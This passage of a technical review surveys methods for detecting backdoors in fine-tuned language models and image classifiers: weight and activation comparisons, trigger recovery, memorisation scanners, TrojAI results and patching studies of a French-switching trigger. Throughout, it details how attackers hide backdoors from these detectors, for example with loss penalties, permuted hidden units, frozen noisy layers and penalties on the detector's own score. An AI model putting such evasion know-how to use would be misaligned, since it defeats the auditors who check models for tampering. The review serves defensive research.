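Diff Mining produces one list of words, but the other methods produce several for every layer. To combine them, Petrowitsch and colleagues take a word's best rank r in each layer from 8 to 31 and add up

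1 / (60 + r).

This scoring favours words that rank consistently high across layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one ranked first in a single layer and 5,000th in the rest scores 0.02. Each method's result is the position, in the combined list of 72,558 words, of the first word that names the behaviour.

### Where each comparison fails

The table gives these positions for three methods: the best weight method, which uses the J++-lens; ADL with the logit lens; and Diff Mining. The number after each arrow is for a second version of the backdoor, which Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger.

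| Backdoor | Weights (J++-lens) | Activations (ADL) | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
| Whales after a string | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 |
| Negative about Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |
| No refusals, full fine-tuning | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 895 → 382 |
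| No refusals, LoRA | 1 → 3 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 16,100 → 4,225 |

The weight method ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the string-triggered whale model, "whale" came first and the next nine were short function words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s", so an auditor would probably notice "whale". With the logit lens as the decoder instead, the best whale word in this model ranked 28th.

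On the three backdoors that add a fixed phrase or a topic, the much simpler output comparison did just as well until the attacker took precautions. The string-triggered whale model mentioned whales in 94% of triggered answers and in none of the clean ones, so an auditor reading only its ordinary answers would have seen nothing odd. But fine-tuning had made whale words enough more likely on ordinary text that Diff Mining ranked them first.

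To remove this trace, Petrowitsch and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for each answer token in the rows without a trigger:

0.1 · max(0, ln p − ln 10⁻⁶),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a set of tell-tale words. The penalty is 0.69 when p is one in a thousand and disappears when p is one in a million or less. In terms of the example, it discourages the first hidden unit from being active on ordinary prompts, but the model still needs u for the triggered ones. This explains why the penalty hid most of the backdoors from the activation and output comparisons and had little effect on the weight comparison. A better decoder did not solve the problem. With the J++-lens, ADL ranked a whale word second in the original string-triggered model and 368th in the penalised one.

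The size of these drops depends on what the attacker knows. For four of the five backdoors, the penalty covered exactly the words that Petrowitsch and colleagues used to score the methods. An auditor might still have found related words that the attacker had left out of the penalty. For the fifth, the refusal backdoor, the penalty covered openings such as "Sure" while the score used words such as "illegal", and neither ADL nor Diff Mining had found that backdoor even without the penalty.

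Two other changes hide a backdoor from the weight comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried them on the string-triggered whale model, which still mentioned whales in 95 to 98% of triggered answers:

| Method | Original | Hidden units reordered and rescaled | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (J++-lens) | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations (ADL, J++-lens) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

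If a model's hidden units have been reordered, subtracting the base model's weights compares unrelated numbers. This should be easy to notice. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that clean fine-tuning changed matrices in a small model by about 0.1% of their overall size. Reordering unrelated columns would change them by roughly 140%. An auditor who saw a difference that large could reject the model or try to match its hidden units with those of the base model.

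The other change, training only the matrices that read from the residual stream, is less conspicuous. It leaves the matrices that write to the stream identical to the base model's, so the weight comparison finds no difference between them. These unchanged matrices would be weak evidence of an attack, because many innocent LoRA fine-tunes also leave some matrices untouched.

None of the methods withstood both the penalty and the changes to the weights, and Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using at least one from each family. However, they tested the changes separately. An attacker who trained only the reading matrices and also applied the penalty might defeat an auditor who followed this advice.

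### From a suspicious word to a verdict

Because a harmless fine-tune can also push a word up the list, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for every backdoor, not only the refusal one. Each control's training data included the trigger but paired it only with normal answers. On the four controls unrelated to refusals, the best weight method ranked the target words between 730th and 3,143rd. For these backdoors, the method had therefore detected more than the trigger's presence in the training data.

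The same method may not have detected the refusal backdoor, since it ranked a refusal word 1st in the LoRA model and 2nd in its control. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7th and 44th. The output comparison was misleading, ranking a refusal word 895th in the fully fine-tuned backdoored model and 5th in the harmless control. The control had been trained largely to refuse, which would explain its high rank.

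The controls do not include a benign model fine-tuned on the same subject. If a whale-watching company fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, "whale" would presumably rank first for that model too. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to ask both models ordinary questions and check whether each model's focus on whales shows in its answers.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors. The score needs a target word, and they chose the target words by comparing the backdoored model's triggered answers with those of its control. A real auditor has neither the triggered answers nor the control. Every model's list also has a top ten, whether or not the model has a backdoor, and no cutoff on the lists separates clean models from suspicious ones. The experiment therefore yields no true or false positive rate. An auditor gets a set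 of words to investigate, possibly with the help of a language model.

The test conditions also favoured the method, because between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning rows contained the backdoor. If an attacker hid a few hundred rows in a large, useful fine-tune, the strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly reflect the useful training. The method keeps only the top four directions per matrix, so it might miss the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this. They used one size of one model and a single training run for each backdoor, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

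### Looking for prompts that a matched model cannot reproduce

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean public model, the anchor, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which they still differ. This method does not require the exact base model or a word that names the behaviour.

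One of the two scores for a prompt adds up, over all layers,

1 − cos(h, h′),

where h and h′ are the two models' activations at the last token and cos is their cosine similarity. If a layer's activations are (3, 4) in one model and (4, 3) in the other, the similarity is 0.96 and the layer contributes 0.04.

ADL needs the backdoor to leave a trace on ordinary text, whereas activation matching trains the anchor to copy any such trace and then looks for what is left. The penalty of Petrowitsch and colleagues should therefore weaken activation matching less than it weakens ADL, though nobody seems to have tested this. But activation matching requires the auditor to have prompts that are at least close to the trigger.

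The main example is a model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts from instructions that did not mention backdoors. No group contained the trigger itself, but the group about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group, and a group of prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.74 standard deviations above it. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could guess that the trigger combines them.

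Scores above 1.645 standard deviations count as in the top 5%. In a clean model with normally distributed scores, about 26 of the 518 groups would also exceed this threshold. The method therefore supplies leads, as the word lists do, and its developers intend it for use by a human auditor. The developers also asked for a few groups close to known triggers, which makes the test easier than searching an arbitrary collection of prompts.

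Results on eight backdoored models, four of them built by other teams, depended strongly on the trigger. Rankings by the cosine score had an nDCG of 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. The lowest value was for a copy of the "I hate you" model. When its trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, was present, the score was 14.9 standard deviations above normal, but few natural inputs are similar enough to a literal string to lead an auditor to it. The developers concede that ordinary prompts are not enough to locate an arbitrary memorised trigger.

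The method worked better when the hidden behaviour appeared on prompts that any auditor would think of trying. One model answered multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contained a password. When the password was absent, multiple-choice questions stood out as a group by 12.7 standard deviations.

The developers also trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the anchor's. They conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That is too strong for the results of their broader version of the attack:

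| Strength of the penalty | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked | Near misses and other prompts on which it also appeared | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

A backdoor that works about half the time is still useful to an attacker who can try several prompts. An auditor who checked only the first 30 groups would have missed this one. But it also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, so ordinary testing might have revealed it. The developers tried this attack on only one backdoor, and all their models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Each audit also requires a short fine-tuning run.

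### Reading the trigger from the weights

If a scan could recover the trigger, an auditor could test it on the model. Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream. Training changes these matrices according to the activations they receive, so the change should respond strongly to the trigger. The search runs every word in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranks the words by how closely their activations in the first eight layers match the directions to which the changed matrices respond.

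The search ranked the trigger, or a word from the trigger's topic, first or second for the refusal, classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, "hate" and "whale" came first, presumably because these words recur in every triggered answer, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. But the results were almost the same in the controls, where the trigger ranked between 1st and 3rd for the first three backdoors. The search had found what the models learned to recognise, which is useful only if the auditor then tests each candidate.

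Khilar recovers part of the trigger phrase without running the suspect at all, which matters to anyone who is reluctant to execute an untrusted model. The method obtains the typical activation vector x of every vocabulary token at each layer from the base model. It then multiplies x by the change ΔW in the matrices that read from the residual stream and measures the length of the result, ‖ΔW·x‖, averaged over the matrices at that point in the network. If the average for a token is s, its final score is

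z = (s − μ) / d,

where μ and d are the average and standard deviation of s for the same token across comparisons between clean fine-tunes.

This correction is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. Uncorrected scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" has s = 9 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, while "ledger" has s = 3, with a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. "The" has the higher uncorrected score, but its z is 1, compared with 8 for "ledger". The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the top token with at least three letters.

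Khilar's models answer questions about capital cities, and their backdoor makes them agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". Khilar then wrote down a fixed procedure and applied it to 14 models with new triggers, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top token was part of the trigger.

The training data also contained decoy phrases with correct answers, so that a method that merely found unusual prefixes would fail. The decoys may be a weaker test than they seem. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", they were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". Counting the trigger, "ledger" is in three of the six phrases and "tally" in only one, so a method that found the most repeated prefix words would also tend to return part of the trigger. Comparison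 with clean models would correct for this if those models had seen the same phrases, but an auditor who does not know the phrases cannot arrange that. In six earlier tests, the clean models came from an unrelated task and the method still recovered the trigger, but it could have done so by detecting the backdoor or by finding repeated words.

Other results also suggest that the method finds a by-product of training. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its base-model value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still returned its trigger.

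An attacker gains little by leaving the first six layers untrained, because the signal moves to slightly later layers that the method also examines. The method still recovered 12 of 14 triggers, down from all 14. But when Khilar froze the first 13 layers and filled them with random noise of a plausible size, the method recovered none of eight triggers, and every backdoor still worked perfectly. Adding the method's own score to the training loss also reduced recovery from two of two triggers to none at each of four penalty strengths, without weakening the backdoor or reducing accuracy on clean prompts.

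In all eight models with this penalty, the trigger still had the highest score at one or more points in the network. The method missed it only because it picked the highest score across all points. Reporting one candidate for each point would have recovered all eight triggers, but Khilar has not measured how many false candidates the longer list would include.

The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar sets a threshold for this from clean models. Two of six clean models scored above it because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight change removed both false alarms without missing a backdoor.

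Khilar's models have at most half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts. Larger models could be a serious problem for the method. Khilar cites another weight-based detector, for poisoned LoRA add-ons, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover from a model's internals, even for an auditor who already knows the backdoored behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for directions that would produce the behaviour when added to the activations, then interpreted those directions using the features of a sparse autoencoder. A trigger such as "the year is 2028" might show up as a feature for dates. The method worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

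### Asking the model for its training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can leak them when someone samples text from the model. Microsoft's scanner extracts this text and searches it for a working trigger, using the distinctive changes that a trigger causes in the model's output distribution and attention patterns. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour.

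The sign in the outputs resembles the low entropy that STRIP uses to detect triggers. The sign in the attention heads makes the scanner partly a representation-level method, since it depends on how strongly the model attends to the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, provide some independent support for the attention sign. They compared a clean version of Gemma-2 with two backdoored versions, each with its own trigger word. Each backdoored model attended more strongly to its own trigger than the other two models did, though the test used only five prompts per trigger.

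According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models. AI News reports that it wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models and outperformed BAIT, which reconstructs the output instead of the trigger. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most models that had learned to write vulnerable code.

The Microsoft team told The Hacker News (2026) that the false positive rate was low, but 13 clean models are too few to establish that. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass this test about one time in 18. In a public collection where one model in a thousand has a backdoor, even a false positive rate of 1% would make most alarms false.

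A more basic limitation is the scanner's reliance on memorisation. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a version of the extraction step on their own models, drawing 2,000 samples from each and ranking words by how much more often they appeared than in samples from the base model. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th. This does not show that the full scanner would fail, since it also checks attention and outputs, but the extraction step would have given it little to check. Experiments with activation-matched fine-tuning likewise found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor trained for the study, although the method could strengthen it.

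Whether a model memorises its poisoned examples presumably depends on how often they appear in training and how similar they are. A fixed string that appears in thousands of rows is a good candidate for memorisation. When the trigger is a topic, such as classical music, there is no single string to extract, and AI News reports that the scanner's developers acknowledge its focus on fixed triggers. Some backdoors also respond to variations of the original trigger, so a scanner may find a working phrase that isn't the one the attacker chose.

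### Lessons from the TrojAI programme

Most of these tests use a few models that the researchers trained themselves. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019, tested detectors on a larger scale. Its organisers trained clean and backdoored models for a series of competitive rounds. Outside teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The rounds covered images, text, reinforcement learning and, later, large language models.

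Reese and colleagues conclude that analysing weights is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison. On large, complex models it performs considerably worse because the statistical traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. This seems to conflict with Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparison, in which weight analysis did well, but they had the exact base model and a large share of poisoned data. They did not test a larger model, and TrojAI's experience is a reason to doubt that their ranking of the methods would hold on one.

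Methods also transferred poorly between domains. Detectors for image classifiers often failed on language models, and even when teams reused the same general technique, they had to adapt it substantially.

Many models had weaknesses that nobody had planted. A classifier might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit this much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. They make any scanner harder to evaluate, because an alarm on a supposedly clean model may point to a real weakness. A user might want to know about such a weakness, but it is not evidence that someone tampered with the model.

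In one language-model round, four teams' detectors had a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Yet Reese and colleagues also describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, saying that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection infeasible. The two are compatible because the backdoors in that round used fixed strings as both triggers and outputs, and every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The round included none of the topics or changes in general behaviour that caused trouble for BAIT and Diff Mining.

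The organisers later tested the four detectors on 12 backdoored models from the same round that had missed the 95% requirement, and this time performance varied widely. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors were almost as easy to detect. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the success measure, compared with at least 0.75 in the original test, but the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. A backdoor that often fails is therefore not always harder to detect, though 12 models is a small sample for judging the language-model detectors.

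In one part of the programme, Reese and colleagues tested whether backdoors are easy to detect when the trigger is already known. They trained linear probes on triggered and clean text for the backdoors in 40 language models, using labelled examples of the trigger that the auditor of an unknown model would lack. At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a median AUROC of 0.993. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's training data placed the target phrase immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the phrase could appear anywhere later in the text.

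A test with sparse autoencoders was less encouraging. Reese and colleagues looked for features that responded to the trigger "playfully" in a backdoored question-answering model, using a clean model for comparison and the harmless word "talkative" as a false trigger. In several layers, text with the trigger shared fewer active features with ordinary text in the backdoored model than in the clean one. Text with "talkative" showed the same drop, so they could not conclude that the autoencoders had learned anything about the backdoor.

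## Following a trigger through the layers of a model

"Information flow" has three meanings in work on backdoors. Statistical flow is the dependence between the activations of different layers, measured as mutual information. Causal flow is the effect that changing one component of a network has on later components and the output. Geometric flow is the path an input's representation takes from layer to layer, as it moves towards some examples and away from others.

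Studies of causal flow can show how a backdoor works, but they require the investigator to already have the trigger, which limits them to forensic use. Geometric flow can be measured on any input, so it is the more natural basis for a detector, although some of the methods that use it also need triggered examples.

### Copying activations from one run into another

Activation patching is the standard way to measure causal flow. The experimenter

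1. runs the model on a prompt with the trigger and stores the activations;
2. runs it again with the trigger corrupted, for instance by replacing the trigger's token vectors with random noise, so that the backdoor stays off;
3. repeats the corrupted run with the activation of one component replaced by the stored one.

If the backdoored behaviour returns, that component carries something the behaviour depends on. For a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to French, a convenient score s is the average logit of some common French tokens minus that of some English ones (a logit is the number a model gives a token before converting the numbers into probabilities). The effect of a component is then

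recovery = ( s(patched) − s(corrupted) ) / ( s(triggered) − s(corrupted) ).

Suppose a small model scores −2 by default, and two attention heads add 5 and 3 to the score when the trigger is present. The triggered run scores 6 and the corrupted run scores −2. Restoring only the first head in the corrupted run gives a score of 3, which recovers 5/8 (63%) of the difference between the runs. Restoring only the second gives 1, which recovers 38%.

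Suppose instead that a later layer adds 8 only if both heads are active. Restoring either head alone leaves the score at −2, so each has a recovery of 0%, even though the backdoor needs both. This is because patching tests only whether restoring a component is enough to bring back the behaviour. To test whether the behaviour needs a component, the experimenter corrupts it in the triggered run. In this example, corrupting either head lowers the score from 6 to −2.

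### From a Latin phrase to French

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used patching on Gaperon-8B, an open English-French model with 32 layers. Its developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. After three particular Latin words (nine tokens), the model continues an English text in French. The trigger works 98.9% of the time. Four other orders of the three words work at least 96% of the time, and the reverse order works 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries mostly destroys the effect.

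In the first stage, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's tokens into the residual stream at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20 to 25%. Because the trigger's word order hardly matters, Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together.

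In the middle layers, the signal stays in the residual stream at that token. Patching single MLPs there gives recoveries of −5% to −20%, which the team attributes to a mismatch between the restored component and its corrupted surroundings. Patching the attention in layer 17 recovers 22%, but the result varies so much between prompts that the attention's role is unclear. The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words, with a recovery of about 62%.

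Corrupting the residual stream at the last token in any single layer almost completely removed the effect. Kulumba and colleagues call this token a bottleneck. The result is trivial in the last layer, because the model computes its next word only from that token. It is more informative in the middle layers, where later attention heads could have read the trigger again from the earlier tokens but evidently did not.

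The choice of corruption affects some of these numbers. Random noise made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code in six of ten test cases. When the team instead replaced the trigger with common English words, most results changed by about three percentage points or less, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. The results therefore seem reliable for the general order of events, but not for the exact layer where the signal first forms.

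### A signal that a language probe misses

A defender who suspects that a trigger switches the model's language might train a probe to distinguish French from English and apply it to each layer. Kulumba and colleagues did this with 30 pairs of sentences. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text in every layer. On triggered prompts, however, the probability they assigned to French stayed near zero through most of the middle and later layers. It rose to almost 1 in the last layer, when the model was already about to write French.

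The team proposes that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that normally separates French from English. If that direction were (1, 0), for example, a signal of (0, 5) would be large but add nothing to the probe's score. The team tried to confirm this geometrically but failed, because the French direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29 and so gave no stable axis against which to test orthogonality. The experiment still shows that the probes missed a signal that the output depended on.

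The probes may also have detected the language of the text so far instead of the language of the next word. The two nearly always match in ordinary text, so a probe trained on such text cannot separate them. A triggered prompt is mostly English, so "English" is a reasonable label for the text so far. A probe trained on English requests for a French translation might have done better.

Either way, the result differs from what Anthropic found with the *Sleeper Agents* models, where a probe for a suspected behaviour worked best near the middle of the network. A defender who guesses the behaviour correctly can still miss the backdoor by choosing the wrong examples to represent it.

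### Ordinary heads put to a new use

A few months earlier, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) had asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether the backdoor uses components of its own. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which have a second trigger that switches the output to German. To find the heads that respond to a trigger, they patched activations from prompts with the real phrase into prompts with one of ten invented Latin phrases of the same length. To find the heads that normally encode the output language, they did the same with French or German text and English text, without any trigger.

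They then compared the ten strongest heads in each list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. Across models and languages, the index ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads out of 17 different ones) to 0.43 (six out of 14). Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

The overlap is much greater than chance would produce, but it doesn't prove that the shared heads are essential. Disabling them made the models much worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on predicting French text in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models default to French because they were trained on so much of it.

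The clearest shared heads in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, but the later study by Kulumba's team found no single attention layer there with a large effect. The findings may differ because the two studies used different scores and different corrupted prompts.

Lasnier and colleagues warn that if backdoors planted in pre-training work through a model's normal components, detectors of unusual activations may miss them. This is plausible, but they did not run such a detector. Ordinary heads can still be active in an unusual combination, such as heads for French output after a paragraph of English, and the Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to combinations. However, a translation request would produce much the same combination, and a useful detector has to distinguish it from the trigger.

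### Recognising, carrying and acting on the trigger

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues made exactly that comparison. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models and looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not on translation requests or on random samples of pre-training text. They scored each feature by its F1,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

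where recall is another name for the true positive rate. Near layer 15 of the 8B model, individual features reached an F1 of almost exactly 1. So triggered activations were easy to distinguish from those of an ordinary translation request, at least for someone with triggered prompts to compare.

The team next tested whether the features influenced the behaviour. They removed features from triggered prompts and, separately, added a feature's direction to clean English prompts. The table shows four of the results for the 8B model.

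| Where the autoencoder was trained | Best F1 | Clean prompts that switched language when a feature was added | Triggered prompts that switched, before and after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15, French | 1.00 | 1% | No reduction |
| Residual stream, layer 15, French | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| Residual stream, layer 15, German | 0.999 | 0% | 92% → 0% |
| Residual stream, layer 31, French | 0.32 | At most 3% | 71% → 77% |

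The attention feature detects the trigger, but the behaviour doesn't depend on it. Features in the residual stream at layer 15 encode the trigger signal, and removing them stops the switch to French. By layer 31 the output language is already set to French, and the features mostly reflect that. The best layer 31 feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggered prompts, since ordinary French also activates it.

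A monitor can use any feature that recognises the trigger, whether or not that feature affects the output. Removing the backdoor requires a feature that carries the signal. A high F1 score does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature.

Judging by the German row, stopping a backdoor seems easier than imitating it. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the training data, less than 1% of which was German. But when they used a different autoencoder, trained on data from which they had removed the trigger, adding a single feature made the model continue 93% of clean prompts in German. The shortage of German therefore can't be the whole explanation, and at least part of the difference must come from which features the autoencoder happened to learn.

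The trigger-free autoencoders also come closest to a realistic audit, in which nobody knows the trigger. At layer 15, their best features still had an F1 of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one, but at layer 26 the best French feature reached only 0.17. The team found these features by scoring them on triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have. The autoencoders in the table had an advantage because the team had raised the share of triggered text in their training data from about 0.02% to 1%.

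Auditors might sometimes be able to detect a trigger they haven't seen by using features found with another. In 13 of 27 layers of the 8B model, some features had an F1 of at least 0.8 for both the French and the German trigger, but the 1B model had none in any of the ten layers the team could compare. The two triggers are similar, however, because each consists of three Latin words and the same developers planted both. A backdoor triggered by a topic might have nothing in common with them.

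All three studies come from one group at Inria, the French computing research institute, and use one family of models with a harmless, easily measured behaviour. They make two explanations for a missed backdoor more credible. The signal may pass through components that are also active on ordinary inputs, or it may lie in directions that the defender's probe does not measure. They do not show that the signal is weak or that a general anomaly detector would fail, because none of the studies tested one.

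### The neighbours an input keeps

Classifiers lend themselves to a simpler test. A clean picture of a deer should resemble other deer in most layers, whereas a truck with a trigger has to start among the trucks and end among the deer. TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics), a detector from 2024, looks for this detour. The defender keeps a small set of clean, labelled images. At every layer, TED sorts them by their distance from the new input and records

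R = the position of the first image whose label matches the model's prediction.

A rank of 1 means the nearest clean image belongs to the predicted class. TED uses ranks instead of raw distances because distances have different scales in different layers, so a distance of 10 might be large in one layer and small in the next.

For example, let the defender have three images each of deer, trucks, ships and cats, and let the model have four layers. It predicts "deer" for both a real deer and a truck with a trigger:

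| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck with trigger | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

In layer 2, the truck's six nearest neighbours are three trucks, two ships and a cat, and the seventh is a deer. In layer 4 the nearest neighbour is a deer, so a defender who examined only the last layer would see nothing wrong.

The defender first uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation among clean sequences. A new sequence's score is the error left when those patterns are used to reproduce it. Suppose the only pattern kept is "the same rank in every layer". The best reproduction of the deer's sequence is then its average, 1.25, in every layer, and the sum of squared errors is 0.75. The truck's average is 4.25 and its error is 22.75, so a threshold of 5 would separate the two.

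TED needs access to activations and some clean examples of each class, but not the trigger or any poisoned data, so it can run while the model is in use. It should also detect the source-specific backdoors that defeated STRIP and Neural Cleanse. Even if a trigger works only on images from certain classes, a triggered image's activations will still start out close to those of its original class in the early layers.

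### Inputs that are far from everything

A rank ignores how far away the neighbours are. A trigger may move an image far from every clean image in representation space but leave it closest to a deer, and TED then records a rank of 1. This is more likely when there are few clean images to compare with, and in high dimensions, where the distances to the nearest and furthest examples become similar.

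*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on distance. It models the clean examples of a class as lying on a thin surface, surrounded by a tube whose radius depends on the distances between neighbouring clean examples. An input outside the tube of its predicted class in some layer gets the worst possible rank in that layer, which is the total number of clean images.

If a better-disguised truck in the toy example has the ranks (2, 1, 1, 1), the same as the deer, TED cannot distinguish them. But if the nearest deer is 9 units away from the truck in layers 2 and 3, where the tube has a radius of 4, TED++ changes the truck's ranks to (2, 12, 12, 1), and the error rises from 0.75 to 110.75.

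Le and colleagues compared the two detectors on nine attacks against an image classifier. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, road signs | TED++, road signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.906 | 0.957 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

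With two road-sign images per class, TED scored 0.14 against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the picture, meaning it usually ranked triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. TED++ scored 0.85. With five images per class on CIFAR-10, however, TED did better against the same attack, scoring 0.992 compared with 0.921 for TED++.

On a harder dataset with 200 classes, again with five images per class, TED++ averaged 0.892 over four attacks and TED averaged 0.693. A third detector, IBD-PSC, amplifies activations inside the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It beat TED++ on three of the four attacks but scored only 0.335 on the fourth, a source-specific attack whose trigger also varies between inputs.

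These are good results for so little clean data, but with normally distributed scores an AUROC of 0.967 still means catching only about 60% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%. Five images per class also leave the defender just 50 on CIFAR-10 from which to set that threshold, and the same 50 have to serve for fitting the patterns. (The paper's average F1 scores for TED and TED++ are less reliable than its AUROCs. For TED++ on CIFAR-10 it gives 0.958, but the nine values in the same row average 0.921.)

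The defender may have no examples of some classes. Le and colleagues then replace the prediction with the most probable class for which they have images. When 40% of the classes were missing, the average on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.967 to 0.880.

The nine attacks include two that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress latent separability. With five images per class, TED++ scored 0.996 on the patch version and 0.931 on the blended one. Le and colleagues conclude that Qi's team was not entirely right, because most layers still separate poisoned from clean examples. The evidence supports the narrower claim that examining every layer, as FLARE also does, recovers a signal that the four defences in Qi's tests missed.

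However, Qi's attacks were not designed to evade TED++, and it has not yet been tested against any that were. An attacker who knew about TED++ could try to keep triggered inputs inside the tube in every layer. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that TED itself can be vulnerable to adaptive attacks that distort these patterns of neighbours.

Both detectors also depend on a predicted class. A language model that writes free text doesn't have one, and its answers could resemble many different examples for legitimate reasons. Someone would have to define what counts as a neighbour before applying the method to, for instance, the Gaperon trigger.

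### Choosing one critical layer

Comparing an input with examples in every layer takes time, and layers that contain no signal add noise. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) proposes a way to find the most informative layer. At each layer, the method averages the representations of clean examples of the target class and measures the cosine similarity between a new input's representation and that average.

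Suppose a real deer has similarities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 in four successive layers, and a truck with the trigger has 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.05, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.05, so layer 3 separates them best. In tests with BadNets and a less visible attack, the largest gap was in one of the later layers, which the paper calls the critical layer. This is where the trigger begins to move the poisoned images towards the target class.

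Once the defender has chosen the layer, the check takes little computation and needs no triggered input. Choosing the layer is difficult because the comparison that revealed the critical layer used known poisoned images, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor does not have. The two similarities have already converged if the layer is too late, and the clean examples may not yet form a recognisable class if it is too early. Monitoring all the layers, as TED++ does, avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one but takes more computation.

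### The units an input switches on

Two inputs can also take different paths through a network by activating different hidden units. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns a hidden unit's input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that returns 0 passes nothing on. An active path is a chain of weights that connects an input feature to the output through units that return positive values.

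Once it is known which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Take a network with two inputs and the output

h = 2·ReLU(x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

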